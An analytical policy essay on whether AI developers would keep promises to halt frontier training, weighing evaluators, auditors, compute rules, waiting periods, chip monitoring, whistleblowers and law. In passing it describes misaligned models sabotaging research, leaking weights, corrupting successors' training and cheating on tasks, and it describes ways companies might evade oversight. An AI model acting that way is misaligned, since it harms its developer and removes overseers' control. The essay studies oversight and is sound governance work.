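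Anthropic tried to tie its hands with the original Responsible Scaling Policy. The actual pauses are closer to sunk costs. When Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, it gave up something it can't recover, but the delay didn't reduce what it would lose by halting again or increase what it would lose by breaking a commitment later. The delay is evidence about S and leaves the rest of the condition unchanged.

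The delay is fairly weak evidence that Anthropic is cautious, because it probably set research back by only a few days. A less cautious company might accept that to influence legislation or impress recruits. If such a company would do so half the time, the delay raises the chance that Anthropic is cautious from 20% to only about 31%. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported that Anthropic paused general releases at the same time. That pause is easier to observe, but a less cautious company might do it for the same reasons. Still, the delay and the pause together are evidence against Mowshowitz's reading in October that the only thing Anthropic would do on its own about the pace of development was bring in embedded evaluators.

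Speeches are weaker evidence than either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, at a time when Amodei was already calling for a slowdown. Someone can consistently want a common speed limit and still move fast until there is one. But a company that didn't care about the danger could make the same speeches.

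### When misalignment threatens the developer

The best reason to think that a developer would keep a promise to halt is that misalignment could harm the developer itself, whereas misuse mostly harms other people. A misaligned model works inside the company first, where it could damage systems, leak the weights, or corrupt the training of its successors. In the worst case, people lose control of AI altogether, and the company's leaders and their families suffer with everyone else.

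Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports part of this argument. For the types of misalignment it considers most relevant, the company judges catastrophic harm from customers' use to be unlikely compared with harm from its own use. A developer that believed its newest model was dangerous in this way would want to stop for its own sake. If S is 5, the halt in the first example becomes worthwhile:

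0.3 × 5 + 5 = 6.5, which is more than 6.

Most of that sum does not depend on anyone detecting anything. This is a serious objection to the idea that promises to halt are empty, because it applies to exactly the danger for which developers find it hardest to prove that they have stopped.

How large S gets depends on what the leaders believe. One way to write it is

S = q × D × r,

where q is the probability they give to a disaster if they continue, D is what they would lose in it, and r is the share of that risk they would remove by halting. Suppose D is 100, or 20 times the penalty for a detected breach, and halting would remove half the risk. S is then 1 if they put the chance of disaster at 2%, and 5 if they put it at 10%. They would keep the promise at anything above 9%.

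Halting alone protects a company from much less of the danger if rivals would soon build the same kind of model. With r at 0.1, its leaders would halt only if they put the chance of disaster above 45%. They might even think that halting would make things worse by leaving the frontier to less careful companies. Anthropic gave that argument for dropping its pause commitment, and companies could still make it however frightening the evidence becomes.

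Developers are most likely to see a halt as being in their own interest when the danger comes from one of their own models or training methods and would hurt them first, as when a model attacks its own company's systems. The incidents of 2026 came close to this, and the companies did stop the work involved. Developers are less likely to see a halt that way when the danger would come from advanced AI in general, because stopping one company's work would then do little to protect that company.

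The evidence also has to convince people who have strong reasons to doubt it. Someone who thought disaster was likely would probably not be running a frontier company. In its August report, Anthropic judged that the expected harm from known misalignment was low and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. With beliefs like those, S is small. Amodei writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has no threshold, test or outside judge, and it depends entirely on the people with the most to lose from a halt changing their minds.

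Even if most developers would change their minds, one might not. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of recognizing the danger in time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The most optimistic developer may continue, which lowers r for the others and weakens their reason to stop.

Self-interest also limits the effect of the promise. In the example, a developer with S above 6 would halt without a promise, and one with S below 4.5 would not halt even with one. The promise changes the outcome only when S is between 4.5 and 6, a range as wide as pL, which is 1.5 here. If a company could withdraw the promise for less than 1.5, the range would be narrower.

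## How a halt could be verified and enforced

Better verification alone would not make the developer in the invented example keep its promise to halt. Even if the chance of detection, p, rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the developer would still do slightly better by breaking the promise. The penalty, L, would also have to rise, or the developer would have to lose less by halting.

### Evaluators inside the company

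In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step" for verifying any commitment about the pace of development, and said Anthropic would accept them whether or not its rivals did. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and most details of its models' architecture, but encourages its staff to speak to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

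An evaluator with this access could probably check a halt by reading the schedule of training jobs and asking engineers what they were working on. Excluding architecture details would hardly affect that check, but excluding customer data and legal advice might. Customer data would help show whether chips that supposedly serve customers are really training a model, and the company's lawyers may have advised on whether the condition for a halt had been met.

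Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing. It can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and it has the final say on what belongs in them, but METR is allowed to tell the public how much access it had. When METR studied the acceleration of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. A finding about a halt should need less redaction, since a statement that no frontier training took place between two dates gives competitors little to copy.

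*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR discloses) and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The October terms, published a month later, settle part of this because they rule out a veto. But METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In its October review, METR agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards were good.

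The objections about staff and authority are harder to dismiss. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed only the chemical and biological section of one Anthropic risk report. SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and sent more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Six people can't give that much scrutiny to everything Anthropic trains, and they could easily miss work on rented computers outside the company's own systems. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, but those regulators can penalize a bank, while METR can only publish its findings.

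Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic had already engaged the consulting firm Accenture in September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's half is about $200 million a year, or roughly one day of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but neither exists yet. Anthropic is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofit evaluators would use their own funds.

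### Outside auditors

An auditor usually examines a company's records against a standard and then leaves. An audit costs less than a permanent team, but it gives the company more opportunity to fix or hide problems beforehand.

Six companies are about to hire auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Accord's four layers are controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, or "morally binding" as quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*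 (Free Press Journal).

The companies are due to hire auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies will also form internal safety teams by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31. The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

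Auditors might eventually assess risk directly. In the AI Futures Project's most ambitious option, the government sets a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and several outside assessors estimate whether each company is below it. A company that caught its model sabotaging research would then have a reason to withdraw that model, which might reduce the danger more than a general slowdown. But companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile government could use a subjective score to punish a company it disliked. Auditors would also find a probability of catastrophe much harder to defend than a count of chips.

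### Rules on how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project has a simpler proposal that relies on such counts. Each frontier developer would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the effective total would be about 10%.

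In Larsen and Dean's example of a company disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing and customers take 19%. This rule would cut the first figure more than sixfold, counting the spillover, and multiply the second by 3.7. To sell that much more, the company would probably have to lower its prices for everyone. Its revenue would still rise as long as prices fell by less than

1 − 19/70 ≈ 73%.

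A company with paying customers loses less from a halt because their money helps it keep paying for chips and data centers, so it is less likely to have to cancel orders it would want later. It still loses research progress, and it also loses money if it can't find enough customers or has to cut prices by more than 73%.

Auditors with extensive internal access would check that computing reported as serving customers was actually used for that. Billing records should help, since real customers pay invoices. The obvious way for a company to cheat is to have a friendly outside firm generate training data with the company's model and sell the data back, so the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

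The 25% for safety is harder to police because much research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a better way to detect when a model cheats on its tasks makes the model safer, but it also improves reinforcement learning, because the model is rewarded for cheating less often. A regulator who knew less than the company would struggle to classify such work.

The group proposes making companies publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this computing for capabilities research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that it had published the work, whatever the work was about. But researchers might avoid using the company's best algorithms in safety experiments, to avoid revealing them, and so learn less about the models that matter most. The group suggests starting with a 5% minimum, which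 would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic now keeps each model that advances the frontier out of its capabilities research for 14 days after training. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei wants Congress to require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend that substantially.

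Anthropic released Fable 5 and, 84 days later, Fable 5.1. If new models finish training at the same intervals, a 14-day wait covers a sixth of the time each model is the newest, and a 60-day wait covers about 70%. With a 90-day wait, the next model would be ready before researchers could use the current one, so they would always be at least one generation behind. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier.

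Estimated delays from these rules range from weeks to months. A waiting period also reverses the usual deployment restriction, because the company may sell a new model to the public before its own researchers may use it to build the next one. Outsiders could then find problems before the model had influenced its successors.

An evaluator could check compliance by searching the logs of the new model's internal use, but would have to decide what counts as improving future models. This can be unclear when, for example, an engineer asks the model to fix a bug in software that handles both training and customer requests, or a safety researcher uses it to build a monitor that later makes RL more reliable. Amodei accepts that AI's part in AI research is a spectrum, from models that make routine calculations more efficient to models that build their successors without people, and that any line drawn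 on it needs a principled basis.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to sort these cases with practice. It favors exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies used them as a loophole. A rule without exceptions is much easier to enforce, but it prevents safety researchers from using the best model.

### Monitoring chips and data centers

Satellites and power meters can reveal some activity from a distance, but they can't distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one. Equipment inside the data center could distinguish them better. A network tap, for example, monitors the traffic between chips, which differs between training a model and running one for customers. Engineers might also refit data centers so that the chips can run models for customers but can't train a frontier model.

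Software could provide some evidence too. Some chips have a protected area that can produce a signed record of the program it ran, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about a calculation without revealing the rest. The AI Futures Project considers these methods useful extras within one country, where embedded auditors backed by government should be enough. It thinks hardware matters more between countries, because a government could tamper with its own data centers in ways a company probably wouldn't.

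Both kinds of tool need further development, and a carelessly designed tap could expose customers' private requests. The tools also work only at sites inspectors know about, so a serious agreement would have to begin with an inventory of where the chips are.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what evaluators miss, and protecting them costs a company very little. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient to enforce its rule on computing if the penalties were harsh enough.

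California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The engineer most likely to notice a secret training run may not have that job, but California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. That law would help the engineer if the company had broken a halt clause in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, but probably not if the company had only broken a promise made in an essay.

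Whistleblowers will also become a less reliable safeguard if AI agents do more of the research. A secret pretraining run now needs many people, any of whom might object, and it would need fewer if agents mostly managed it.

### What is in force now

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Reach into internal development | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR began in October | Yes, including training | METR can publish criticism |
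| Anthropic's waiting period | Voluntary | Yes, for models that advance the frontier | Damage to its reputation |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 | Depends on the standards due in January | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Yes, developers must manage risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but tied to the EU's AI Act | Yes, though less clearly for models that never go on sale | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

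None of these lets an outsider order a halt on the ground that a model is misaligned. SB 53 can enforce a halt only if the developer's own framework provides for one, and signatories of the EU Code decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the Californian fine would hardly influence a decision worth hundreds of millions. The European fine could, because 3% of a year's revenue at that rate is about $2 billion, while withholding one model for six weeks would cost an estimated $780 million.

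SB 53 has two further gaps. First, it applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that New York's RAISE Act shares, as Lawfare notes. Second, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. The law may therefore not cover some very capable models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that threshold, above 10^25 operations.

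SB 53 also lets a developer amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore raises the penalty for secretly breaking a promise to halt but does little to stop a company from withdrawing the promise, as Anthropic did in February.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends a stronger law that would also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November Amodei added that the government should be able to block internal training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to avoid judgment calls. Such a law would deal with the withdrawal problem, since a company can't repeal it.

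Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone isn't enough. It is a particularly weak way to enforce a halt, because a company that secretly kept training and hurt nobody would have no victim to compensate.

### False statements to investors

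A listed company that lied about a pause could be liable for securities fraud. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against it, prohibits false or misleading statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. If Anthropic, now listed, told investors that it hadn't started pretraining its next model when executives knew it had, that would be a false statement of present fact. The rule also covers half-truths, such as announcing that one run had stopped while hiding that an almost identical run had replaced it.

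A promise about the future is much harder to sue over. Courts generally don't treat a sincere promise as fraud just because the company later changes its mind, and US law shields many forecasts that come with proper warnings. It is also difficult to sue over a statement that was true when made but later became false. OpenAI took three weeks to disclose its October restart. If a listed company did the same, its lawyers could argue that the original announcement had been accurate, and courts disagree about when a company must update such a statement.

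Investors who sue must also show that the lie lost them money. This might be hard, because some shareholders would be glad to learn that the company had never stopped. The share price would be more likely to fall if the discovery led to a government investigation or drove away customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't have to prove such a loss. It also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, which gives an engineer who knows about a secret training run a reason to report it.

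Securities law makes secretly breaching a halt more expensive for a listed company, but it has little effect on a company that openly resumes training.

### Combining verification, penalties and joint restraint

If a joint halt costs each company half as much as halting alone, the cost in the example falls from 6 to 3.

| Change | Cost of the halt, C | Detection, p | Penalty, L | pL + S | What the developer does |
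|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.3 | 5 | 2.5 | Breaks the promise |
| Better verification | 6 | 0.9 | 5 | 5.5 | Breaks it |
| Larger penalty | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | 2.8 | Breaks it |
| Joint halt | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 2.5 | Breaks it |
| Verification and a larger penalty | 6 | 0.9 | 6 | 6.4 | Keeps it |
| Verification and a joint halt | 3 | 0.9 | 5 | 5.5 | Keeps it |

In this example, none of the three changes is enough alone, but verification combined with either of the others is enough. When p is 0.9, the penalty has to rise only from 5 to about 5.6. A joint halt may also raise S, because a company that stops removes more of the danger to itself when its rivals stop too.

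*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by GovAI, describes how a joint halt might work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the other developers receive a warning and pause related work. They then analyze the danger and suitable precautions, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. In the mildest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

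American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim seems weak because the companies kept releasing new models throughout the autumn, but even a weak suit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage talks with competitors.

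Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement with its competitors, and neither do companies that each obey the same law. Legislation is therefore the safest route to a joint halt. Amodei similarly wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

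### Including China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, so the US could halt alone for roughly that long and stay ahead. The group argues that even a temporary halt could be worthwhile if American companies used it to improve their security, because at present China might steal a very capable model soon after they built it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

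Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He favors safety talks with China while the US keeps its controls on chip exports. These policies may conflict, since China has less reason to accept limits on its AI development from a country that already restricts its chip supply.

A halt would be much harder to verify between two countries than within one. The US government can choose auditors for American companies by itself, but two countries would have to agree on who could enter each other's data centers and what inspectors could see. An inspector who can confirm that a training run has stopped may also learn how the other side trains its models. Each country would worry that the other had undeclared chips. The longer an agreement lasted, the more unused computing power either side could turn back to research if the agreement collapsed.

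So far the two governments have moved toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline could help them respond to an accident, but it would not let either side check whether the other has stopped training.
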